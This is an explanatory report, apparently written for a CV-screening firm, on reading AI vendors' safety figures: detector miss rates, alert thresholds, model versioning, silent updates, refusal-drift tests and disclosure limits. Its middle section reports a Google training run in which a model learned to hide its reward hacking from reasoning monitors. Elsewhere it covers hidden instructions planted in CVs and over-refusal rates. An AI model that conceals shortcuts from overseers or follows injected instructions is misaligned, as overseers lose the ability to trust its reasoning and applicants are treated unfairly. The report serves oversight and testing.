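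Another way to estimate how many harmful requests a detector misses is to run a second detector on the same traffic. Suppose the first finds 60 harmful requests, the second finds 50, and 40 appear in both lists. The second detector found two thirds of the requests the first found, so it probably found about two thirds of all harmful requests, which puts the total at about 75. Together the detectors found 70, so they both missed about 5. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works only if the detectors miss requests independently. Two detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss the same requests, which makes the estimate too low.

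### Why flag rates differ between customers

The same detector can flag two customers' requests at very different rates without treating either customer unfairly. Suppose a company that investigates online threats also sends a million requests a month, of which 10,000 contain harmful material. The detector from the earlier example would catch 9,000 of these and wrongly flag 990 harmless requests. The company's flag rate would be about 1%, nine times the screening firm's, and about 90% of the flagged requests would contain harmful material.

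Harmless traffic also differs between customers. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of CVs from nurses and former soldiers, a recruiter that sent a million such CVs would get about 5,000 false flags without any increase in misuse.

The unit of counting can change the false-flag rate even more. If each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, a session with 20 such requests has about a 2% chance of containing at least one false flag. A vendor that reported flagged sessions for a chatbot company and flagged requests for the screening firm would make the chatbot look about 20 times worse.

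Customers may choose different filter settings, and a single abusive user can produce most of a small customer's flags. A fair comparison group therefore consists of customers with a similar use, language mix and filter setting, whose flags the vendor counts in the same unit. If too few customers qualify, the vendor could compare the customer's current flag rate with its earlier rates, but that wouldn't show whether the customer had always had an unusual amount of misuse.

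### Why a rising rate can mean better detection

Suppose the vendor's old detector caught 45% of the firm's 100 harmful requests a month, and its replacement catches 90%. The number of confirmed harmful requests rises from 45 to 90 a month, although applicants are behaving as before. A manager who saw only the totals might stop using the model even though its safeguards had improved.

The firm can correct for this if it knows the detection rates. Dividing 45 by 0.45 and 90 by 0.9 gives 100 in both months. But detection rates are estimates, so the vendor should also run the old and new detectors side by side for a couple of weeks. If the new one finds twice as much harm in the same traffic, the firm knows how much of the rise came from the new detector. It can then start a new trend line.

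A larger review team can have the same effect, because it confirms cases that would previously have waited in a queue.

The firm should be equally suspicious of a falling rate. Applicants may have stopped hiding instructions, or they may have found wording that the detector doesn't recognise. The vendor may also have started to monitor less of the traffic. The firm can narrow this down by checking the share monitored and running its planted CVs again. If the detector now catches 120 of the 200 instead of 180, flags have probably dropped at least partly because it is missing more hidden instructions.

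### Setting an alert threshold

An alert threshold is the count at which someone has to investigate. Customers set it for the figures they receive, so they don't need to know the classifier's own threshold, which the vendor may keep secret.

In the worked example, the firm gets about 36 flags a day. If flags arrive independently, the daily count will typically vary by about the square root of the average, which is 6. A common rule is to set the alert at three times this variation above the average, or 54 flags. That would cause roughly one false alarm a year. Setting it at twice the variation above the average, or 48 flags, would cause nearly one a month, which some teams will accept in return for earlier warning.

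The 54-flag limit could miss a tripling of harmful requests. Only about 3 of the 36 daily flags are for harmful requests, so a tripling would add just 6 flags, which is within an ordinary day's variation. The firm can detect smaller increases by counting over a longer period.

| Period | Usual flags | Alert above | Rise in harmful requests needed to reach the alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 36 | 54 | To about 7 times the usual number |
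| Week | 254 | 302 | To about 3.3 times |
| Month | 1,090 | 1,189 | To about 2.1 times |

Daily counts can catch a sudden attack and monthly counts can catch a slow increase, so it makes sense to use both. The 36 hours of human review also make the monthly alert much more sensitive. If the firm reviews every flag and counts only the confirmed cases, it expects 90 a month and can set the alert at about 118. A rise of around one third in harmful requests would then trigger it.

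Flags do not arrive independently in practice, because applications may peak on Mondays and one person may submit the same CV to 50 vacancies. The firm should compare each Monday with earlier Mondays and widen the limits if its records vary more than the simple calculation predicts. Three months of records from a period without known problems would be a reasonable start. The firm should also set a lower limit, because a day with only 5 flags may mean the detector has failed.

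Some events are too serious to judge by a statistical threshold. If the model sends one applicant's medical history to another, the firm should investigate that case immediately, whatever the monthly average is.

### Google's training error

Even a well-defined figure can mislead if the system it measures has learned to affect it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described how Google, during training, accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The penalty gave the model a reason to stop mentioning reward hacking, whether or not it stopped doing it.

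*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's safety report, which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who monitored only the model's language. But features of the model's solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

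The 61% measures how often certain words appeared, though it is easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed. A rough calculation shows how different the two could be. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in an early stretch of training, and that shortcuts later increased by 26%, as suspicious features did.

| Shortcuts | Early in the run | At the end |
|---|---|---|
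| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | about 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | about 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. A dashboard would have shown a 61% improvement if it counted words, a 10% improvement if it counted openly discussed shortcuts, and a 26% deterioration if it counted all shortcuts.

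Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that penalised shortcuts no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change in language. The size of the effect is less certain because the estimate comes from one small run, and a larger model might react more or less strongly.

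The screening firm doesn't train the model, but it could still receive a figure with the same flaw. Suppose the developer reports how often the model's reasoning mentions a hidden instruction in a CV, and the number falls by half. Fewer applicants may be hiding instructions, or the model may be following them without mentioning them in its reasoning. The firm can test whether the model follows hidden instructions by having it score 100 CVs with and without one. If the hidden instruction raises the scores, the model is following it, even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

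Checking results like this will probably become more important. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models' written reasoning will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

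Other harms can't be seen in any single request. Suppose employers interview 12% of applicants under fifty and 8% of similarly qualified applicants over fifty, because the model scores the older group slightly lower. Each CV is harmless and each score looks plausible, so safety classifiers have nothing to flag. The vendor doesn't see hiring outcomes, so the firm has to collect interview rates from employers and compare them by age group, even in months when all the vendor's figures look good.

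## Tying the measures to the model version the customer runs

Each of these measures describes one configuration of the service, and that configuration can change while the model name in the screening firm's code stays the same.

### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a stable name that the developer can point to a newer snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, lists using only the alias as a fault because the weights, prompts and safety filters can change without notice, and nobody can later tie a result to a particular version.

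The model behind some aliases changes often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company announced a new snapshot behind the alias chat-latest four times between 5 May and 6 August 2026. OpenAI recommends a different model for production use. Other aliases are harder to spot, such as gpt-5.6, which looks like a version name although requests to it go to gpt-5.6-sol.

Anthropic's model names can be misleading because an undated name may be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Customers can look up the snapshot behind an alias through the API, as described in Anthropic's German documentation page *Ein Modell abrufen*.

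The screening firm should use a snapshot and move to a new one only after testing it. With an alias, the developer would decide when the firm moves. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, according to its *Models overview*.

### What can change behind a snapshot

A snapshot fixes the weights, but requests also pass through other software. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each next word) can still change. If a model starts to behave differently under the same identifier, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

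System prompts can have a surprisingly large effect on how well a model performs. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, asking for shorter answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and two models did 3% worse on one of them. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the API was unaffected. This kind of change is a greater risk for businesses that buy a finished product than for the screening firm, which writes its own system prompt.

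Classifiers can change an answer without a visible refusal. One of Claude Fable 5's safeguards initially limited the model's help with developing advanced AI models without notifying the user. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) described the policy as "tucked away" in the system card. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Until then, a customer who ran into it would have seen worse answers but no change in the refusal rate.

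Routing errors can affect some customers much more than others. In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how servers shared the load. On Amazon Bedrock, the share never exceeded 0.18%. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so a user could get a long run of bad answers.

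The same post describes a fault in numerical precision, the number of digits a computer keeps in its calculations. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which word was most probable, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic's attempt to fix this exposed a second bug. Its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Because a developer can't announce a change it hasn't detected, customers need to run their own tests as well as receive notices.

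### The Silent Updates Scorecard

A silent update changes a deployed system's behaviour without disclosure tied to a named version and date. In August 2026, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall) examined how well outsiders could track such changes. It scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and assessed seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

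The developers' scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on subjects such as version names, change logs, retirement and safety evaluations. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source and quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether similar evidence had earned similar scores.

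This audit is weaker than having a second person score every company from scratch, because an auditor who starts from the first rater's evidence may miss what that rater overlooked. So a difference of a point or two between companies means little. Findings that no company did something are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

The average score was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, but some of Meta's practices were hard to check because it restricted access to its API during part of the study.

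| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes quantitative safety figures | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders link an API response to the matching safety evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

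Most of these developers publish serious safety tests, but their customers can't confirm that the results apply to the system they are using. The study measured only what outsiders could verify, so the developers may have complete records internally.

None of the seven developers with a chatbot disclosed which model snapshot the chatbot was running. A manager who tries a few CVs in ChatGPT may be testing a different model from the one in the firm's product.

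The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. By default, Azure applies content filters that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b. Groq serves the same weights but does not publish the precision it uses.

Replicate goes furthest in identifying what it runs. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the deployed files that changes if the files do. A customer who records the hash during a test can later check whether the deployment is still identical. Other companies could publish similar hashes, but customers using a closed model would still have to trust that the hash belonged to the model that answered.

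### Following GPT-5 from its system card to the API

A chain of custody is a checkable link from a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether each developer's latest safety document named a unique identifier for the evaluated model, whether customers could still call the model by that identifier, and whether outsiders had enough detail to repeat the evaluation. They found no complete chain at any of the nine developers.

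OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't map one set of names to the other. The screening firm could pin the dated snapshot and save the card, and still not know whether the scores belong to the model it pinned. The firm also couldn't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies governed the tested model, because those policies apply to the whole service. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of gpt-5-main so that its behaviour would not change after researchers had published results.

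Anthropic came closest to fully linking its results to the model version customers run. It states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production. Like OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, these results do not measure how often the live service fails.

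Even when a response includes a dated identifier, the customer has only the developer's word that the weights, prompt and classifiers match those of the evaluated system. The screening firm probably doesn't need stronger proof for everyday use. A written statement that the published scores came from a named snapshot and classifier version would settle most of its doubts.

### Restrictions on outside testing

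Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but it would be more accurate to count one ban and five possible ones. Only Cohere bans it explicitly, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes." The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that these clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

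A developer could use such a clause. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The screening firm has less to fear because, unlike OpenAI, it isn't a direct competitor and only wants to know whether its own product works. Its contract should still give it permission to test.

The study also proposes a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or research. It suggests eligibility could depend on whether they disclose their methods, notify the developer and have no commercial intent. The last condition could exclude the screening firm, which tests models in order to sell a product.

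### Which changes should trigger disclosure

Many rules require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining how much a model's behaviour must change to qualify. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, with thresholds they describe as illustrative.

- A capability trigger applies when benchmark results move beyond a set limit, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears. The developer must then fully re-evaluate the model.
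- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated limit. The developer must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the developer changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, routing or access to tools. It must log the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would help the screening firm most. It would cover a new classifier threshold, which the EU's documentation duty may not cover, and the developer could apply it without measuring anything. A dated log might also have shortened Anthropic's investigation in 2025. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect the two. A customer who saw the change in the log could have suggested the link.

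Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Another practical problem is that customers will stop reading the notices if a developer adjusts its classifiers 20 times a week. The developer could list small changes in a weekly log and send an alert only when a measured rate rises or falls.

A harder objection is that developers may learn to keep their scores steady on the chosen prompts while the model's behaviour drifts on others. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting trusted outsiders keep some of them private, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Someone also has to decide which behaviours to measure, because a limit on average drift could miss a change that affects only nurses' CVs.

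Similar rules already exist for aircraft, medicines and medical devices. Those industries show that disclosure can work even when products change often, although a developer can change a hosted model far more often than a manufacturer changes an aircraft.

### What a useful change notice contains

OpenAI's recent notices vary in usefulness. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a small bug in the way GPT-5.4 processes images, and that some results might improve. The notice gives the date, model and component, but not the size of the effect, which the screening firm would want to know if it handled scanned CVs. On 3 February, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster with unchanged weights, but did not mention numerical precision or whether it had compared the model's answers before and after. The 6 August notice about chat-latest doesn't identify the new snapshot or describe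 what changed.

A hypothetical notice that would help the firm more might read:

> A new classifier for hidden instructions will start checking requests to this snapshot on our own API at 09:00 UTC on 14 March, and on Azure on 20 March. On our fixed test set, it blocks 92% of documents with hidden instructions, up from 85%, and 0.3% of harmless documents, up from 0.1%. The weights and system prompt are unchanged. Customers can use the old classifier until 14 April.

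If the firm's CVs resemble the test documents, its false blocks will rise from about 1,000 to 3,000 a month. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 100 hours a month instead of 33. The firm has a month to test the classifier on its own CVs and find more reviewers. A developer that has to stop an attack in progress may need to make the change first and send the notice afterwards.

### The version fields every figure needs

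A customer should be able to trace each dashboard figure to the configuration that produced it. The following fields would usually be enough.

| Field | Who can supply it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model name requested and snapshot that answered | Customer's code and vendor's response | Reveals moved aliases and fallbacks |
| Host and region | Customer or host | Filters and software can differ between hosts |
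| Version of the system prompt and document source | Whoever wrote them | Separates the customer's own changes from the vendor's |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort and filter level | Customer; vendor for defaults | A changed default can look like a changed model |
| Detector version and a label for its threshold | Vendor | Shows whether two flag rates are comparable |
| Start and end time, with time zone | Whoever calculated the figure | Lets the customer match it to change notices |
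| Test-set version, for test results | Whoever ran the test | Shows whether the questions changed |

Anthropic's API already supplies several of these. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response names the model that produced it, and a usage record lists every attempt. If a classifier declines a request and a second model takes over, a marker in the response shows the switch. But for about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model without a new marker. Counting only markers would undercount the second model's answers, so a firm should log the model name from every response.

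Customers also need to know which product a figure comes from. Anthropic switches models automatically in its Claude apps, but API customers have to set up switching themselves. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also runs its classifiers on files and search results, so an unusual CV could cause a refusal or a switch even if the firm changed nothing.

OpenAI added a Safety dashboard to its API platform in June 2026. It shows a customer's blocked requests by end-user identifier, which partly fills the gap in OpenAI's earlier customer tools. The changelog announcement doesn't mention model versions, so the screening firm should match the figures to its own logs.

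### Detecting a rise in refusals

Customers can run a fixed set of prompts through the model at regular intervals and compare the results. Salesforce, a large business software company, does something similar to check whether AI services are working. Chang and Iyer's *Detecting OpenAI & AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes* describes a dashboard that sends test queries every minute and compares the results with providers' status pages. The dashboard cut Salesforce's response time from over an hour to between 5 and 10 minutes, and OpenAI moved Salesforce to more stable computers because of the dashboard's results. The dashboard measures availability, but a customer could test safety the same way, using different prompts and less frequent tests.

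Suppose the screening firm's model normally refuses 2% of harmless applications, and the firm wants to notice if this rises to 4%. It chooses a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of prompts it needs in each round is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

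where *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.04. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The answer is about 1,140 independent prompts before the change and another 1,140 after it. The firm would expect about 23 refusals in the first round and 46 in the second.

A rise of two percentage points in wrongful refusals between model versions is realistic. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the rate on one test rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Detecting that rise would take about 2,800 prompts in each round, because results vary more between samples when the starting rate is higher.

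The prompts must be independent, so asking 114 questions ten times each would not be enough. But a model that refuses a CV once will often refuse it again, so the firm can use fewer than 1,140 different CVs if it sends the same ones in both rounds and compares the model's two responses to each. If 2.5% of the CVs changed from answered to refused and 0.5% changed the other way, the firm would need only about 590. Sending the same CVs twice would not reduce the number needed if the model refused at random.

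Live traffic would reach 1,140 requests in under an hour, but a rise measured on it might come from a new group of applicants. The fixed set keeps the applications the same, so the firm can look for the cause of a rise in the model, the vendor's software or its own settings.

More frequent testing produces more false alarms. Weekly tests at the 5% significance level would produce two or three a year even if nothing changed. At the 1% level, the firm would expect about one every two years but would need about 1,700 prompts in each round.

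A test of this size would still miss a fault that affected few requests. Suppose misrouted requests had a refusal rate of 20% instead of 2%. If 16% of traffic were misrouted, the overall rate would rise to 4.9%, and the firm could detect the change with about 625 prompts. If 0.8% were misrouted, the overall rate would rise only to 2.14%, and the firm would need more than 150,000 prompts to detect it.

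The firm should count refusals separately from bad answers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. The paper put refusals in the least harmful category, so a model could score well on harm by refusing more. Inspect, a testing tool from UK AISI, records refusals by Anthropic's classifiers separately from ordinary answers.

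An average can also hide a change that is concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) separates real changes in behaviour from noise caused by random variation in the answers and by the AI model that judges them. In one comparison, a single overall score would have missed such a change. The screening firm should therefore report refusals for nurses, former soldiers and laboratory staff separately, which requires enough prompts for each group.

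Customers should also keep their test sets on their own systems. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the planned closing date for the company's Evals platform, a service for running such tests. Any customer with its only copy there would need to move it before that date.

### Testing which model is answering

A fixed test set can show that behaviour has changed, while other tests check whether the model is the one the vendor named. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) collects many answers from an API and many from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how closely the answers match, position by position, and checks whether the two collections differ more than chance would explain. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that this test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. A host could trigger a flag by swapping the model or by running the same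 model at lower numerical precision.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether an API runs the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends a prompt to the API, runs the trusted copy many times on the same prompt, and uses a numerical score to rank the API's answer among the copy's answers. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider that recognised a test could send it to the genuine model.

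Both methods need a trusted copy of the model, which the public can download for Llama but not for GPT-6 or Claude. With a closed model, the screening firm can save a set of answers in January and compare it with a new set in June. The comparison can reveal a change since January, but not whether the January model was the one described in the system card.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these can reveal a change as small as one additional training step. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned them. A test this sensitive may also detect changes that make no practical difference to a hiring score, so the firm should treat a detected change as a reason to rerun its fixed test set.

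*One Token Is Enough* (2026) offers a cheaper check that uses one-token answers, usually a word or part of one. When asked to choose at random, language models tend to pick some numbers more often than others, so the pattern across many short answers can identify a model. *AgentProv* checks models that take actions by testing how they use tools. It would be more relevant if the screening firm let its model email applicants.

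These tests are less reliable against small or deliberate substitutions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found software-only methods unreliable against subtle ones. It also points out that most such tests check whether one model has replaced another, but a service's behaviour can change even when the provider considers the model the same. For example, an identity test could correctly show that the weights are unchanged even though a new classifier blocks twice as many nurses as before.

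The researchers who found software tests unreliable favour hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. This could give customers much stronger evidence of which weights are running. The record would also have to cover the classifiers, system prompt and router to explain a change in refusals.

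## Deciding what to withhold and who else can see it

A developer that has every version field and error rate the screening firm wants may still have good reasons not to send them all. Almost anyone can open an account, so a figure that goes to every customer also reaches attackers, rival developers and the firm's competitors. Instead of refusing outright, the developer can often give the figure to fewer people, in less detail or later.

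### Help to attackers

Suppose a detector catches 92% of hidden instructions overall but only 60% of one type. Publishing the rate for each type would show attackers which type to use. A live count of detections is riskier still, because an attacker could check within minutes whether the detector had caught an attempt.

The same weakness matters just as much to the screening firm, which can't protect itself against a gap it doesn't know about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information about how a developer trains a model to behave well, which generally reveals no specific vulnerability, from details of particular classifiers and monitoring systems, which might. By that distinction, an overall detection rate, updated every quarter, is generally safe to share, while the breakdown by type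 might reveal a vulnerability.

Controlled sharing can also strengthen safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several kinds of weakness, and the companies used the results to improve their safeguards. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

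The developer can give the full breakdown to testers like these and send affected customers a protective instruction. For example, it might ask the firm to have a recruiter read every application submitted in any of five document formats, only one of which is vulnerable. If each format accounts for 1,000 applications a month and a review takes two minutes, the firm spends 167 hours a month on reviews. It would need only 33 if it knew which format was vulnerable. To avoid this much extra work, the developer should name the format in confidence to customers it has vetted, and to everyone once it has fixed the problem.

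### Trade secrets and competition law

Suppliers usually want to protect source code, internal documents and model weights. Schnurr notes that they may also consider performance data sensitive, because disclosing it could affect competition. This concern is reasonable, since a developer that tests its classifier on difficult attacks and reports missing 8% of them may lose sales to a rival that tests on easy ones or reports nothing.

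A competitor cannot learn how to build the classifier from its miss rate. The developer can share the rate under a confidentiality agreement and refer to the threshold by a label instead of giving its value. A developer that discloses its miss rate may lose sales to developers that don't, but large customers could reduce this risk by asking every developer for the same figure on the same test.

Competition law can also limit what a developer shows its customers, because many of them compete with one another. It restricts exchanges of commercially sensitive information between rivals, and an exchange may be unlawful even if the information passes through a shared supplier. If a developer showed twenty recruitment software companies each other's monthly request volumes, the companies could see who was gaining business and perhaps adjust their prices.

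Flag rates are much less revealing than volumes or prices, so a developer can reduce the risk by publishing rates without the volumes behind them. It can also borrow precautions from a 1996 policy in which the US antitrust agencies said they would not normally challenge certain surveys of health care prices and wages. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to cover at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer provides that assurance, but they are still a sensible starting point for discussions with lawyers.

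A third party can also collect data from competing developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Customers could use a similar arrangement to compare safeguards across developers without any developer seeing another's raw data.

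### Legal liability

A developer's lawyers may worry that a dashboard will be used as evidence. If it showed in March that a classifier missed 10% of hidden instructions, an employer facing a discrimination claim in June could argue that the developer knew about the problem and kept selling the service. A customer might also treat a displayed figure as a promise.

Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work by METR on the risk that pressure to disclose will discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, since they might have to report what they find. For example, a developer might choose not to measure its miss rate to avoid having to show customers a poor result on a dashboard.

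But a developer that does measure it already has a record, which a court may order it to hand over. Telling customers early lets them add human review, which makes harm, and therefore a lawsuit, less likely. The developer can give each figure's date and method and label it as an estimate, not a guarantee, but that label should not protect a developer that knows the figure is wrong.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which might make developers more candid. They concede that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, though customers have no reason to want companies protected from such findings.

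### Figures that mislead without context

A flag rate can double because the developer installed a better detector. Explaining the increase is a better response than withholding the figure.

For example, Anthropic publicly reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that the wording "roughly two" would have been more informative.

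Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version of the risk report had little reason to suspect that the result was so close.

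METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is a better model for a dashboard. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores on one index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also reported that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A developer could present a miss rate in the same way, for example as 8%, probably between 5% and 12%, and as high as 15% if borderline cases count as misses.

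When a figure jumps, the developer may need a day or two to find out whether an attack or a broken detector caused it. The developer should still tell customers that it is investigating, because they might want to add human review in the meantime.

### When totals reveal another customer's data

Counts can expose a customer's business even if they include no text from its traffic. Suppose a developer publishes a monthly total of 90 flags for recruitment software, and the total covers only two customers. If one of them, a screening firm, had 55 flags, it can subtract and learn that its competitor had 35.

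The simplest protection is to publish totals only for groups of a minimum size, such as five customers. If five customers have 240 flags between them, a firm that had 55 of those flags learns only that the other four had 185 in total. But if it knows that three of the four are tiny start-ups, it can guess that nearly all of the 185 belong to the fourth. The developer should therefore also withhold any total in which one customer accounts for a large share.

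Changes in membership can reveal the same information. If a sixth customer joins in April and the total rises from 240 to 280, the others will suspect that the newcomer had about 40 flags. Adding new customers in batches makes it harder to work out any one customer's count. A minimum group size is mostly a problem in small markets. For example, there may never be five customers that screen only laboratory staff, and putting the few that do in a broader group would give them a poorer comparison.

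Ranges also hide exact counts. If the developer reports "76 to 100" flags for the two customers instead of 90, the firm can tell only that its competitor had between 21 and 45. However, a rise in the total from 77 to 99 would not show, while a rise from 100 to 101 would move it into the next range and might look important.

A delay makes the information less valuable to competitors, since a sales team could do little with the fact that a rival had 35 flags last spring. Competitors can still work out the number by subtraction, so delay does not protect a customer that needs it to stay secret. Delay also harms safety more than the other methods. If a new trick spread among applicants in June, a comparison published three months late would not show it until September.

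The developer can also add noise, a random number that changes the total slightly before publication. The usual mathematical standard for this is differential privacy. It requires that adding or removing one customer's data change the probability of any published result by no more than a factor of e^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. A common method takes the random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a scale of

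*b* = Δ / *ε*

where Δ is the most that one customer can add to the total. If the developer counts at most 100 flags per customer and sets *ε* to 1, the scale is 100. The noise will then be within about 300 of zero 95% of the time.

That would make a total of 90 worthless, since the published figure could easily be 250 or negative. But if 300 customers had 9,000 flags between them, an error of 300 would be only about 3%. Noise therefore suits service-wide totals much better than totals for small groups. The developer also has to limit how often it publishes. If the true total stayed the same and the developer added new noise every week, a customer could average a year of results and remove most of the protection.

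A simpler answer may be enough for the screening firm. The developer could tell the firm that its flag rate is in the highest quarter of 40 recruitment customers. The firm would learn that its rate is unusual, though not by how much, and very little about any particular competitor.

### Three channels for information

Schnurr suggests choosing a channel according to how sensitive the information is. A supplier can publish general facts, such as a model's purpose and main functions, provided it states which version they describe. It can give more sensitive or specific information to one customer at a time, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. This channel suits performance data, test procedures and questions about the customer's own use. The most sensitive information, such as security vulnerabilities and internal procedures, can go to a regulator or a trusted third party.

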